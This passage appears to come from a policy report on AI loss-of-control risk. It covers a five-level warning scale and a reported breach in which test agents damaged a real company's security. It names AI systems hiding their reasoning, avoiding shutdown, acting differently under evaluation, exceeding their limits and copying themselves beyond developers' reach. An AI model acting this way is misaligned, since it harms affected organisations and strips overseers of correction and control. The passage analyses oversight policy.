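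The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels to make gradual changes easier to recognise. Level 0 means nobody has seen signs of trouble. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that agree. The signs include models that conceal their reasoning, avoid being shut down or behave differently during evaluation.

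The Hugging Face breach would have been hard to place on that scale. The behaviour began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents damaged a real company's security. A government using the scale would need to rate incidents by where their effects occurred. Otherwise, a dangerous escape from a laboratory could receive the same rating as a worrying test result.

Warning levels also have to lead to action. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, a researcher calls loss of control a known danger that people may not recognise when it appears, and recommends systematic monitoring over rushed intervention in a crisis. OpenAI's May observations were the kind of early sign that such monitoring should catch. They had no effect because the people who saw them and the people who could have stopped the tests did not share an understanding of what was happening.

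Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments which fail to invest in resilience may later be forced into extraordinary measures, such as broad restrictions on AI imposed hastily and with little evidence that they would work. If an AI system had already copied itself beyond its developer's reach, even a government willing to shut down every data centre in its own country would depend on other governments to do the same.
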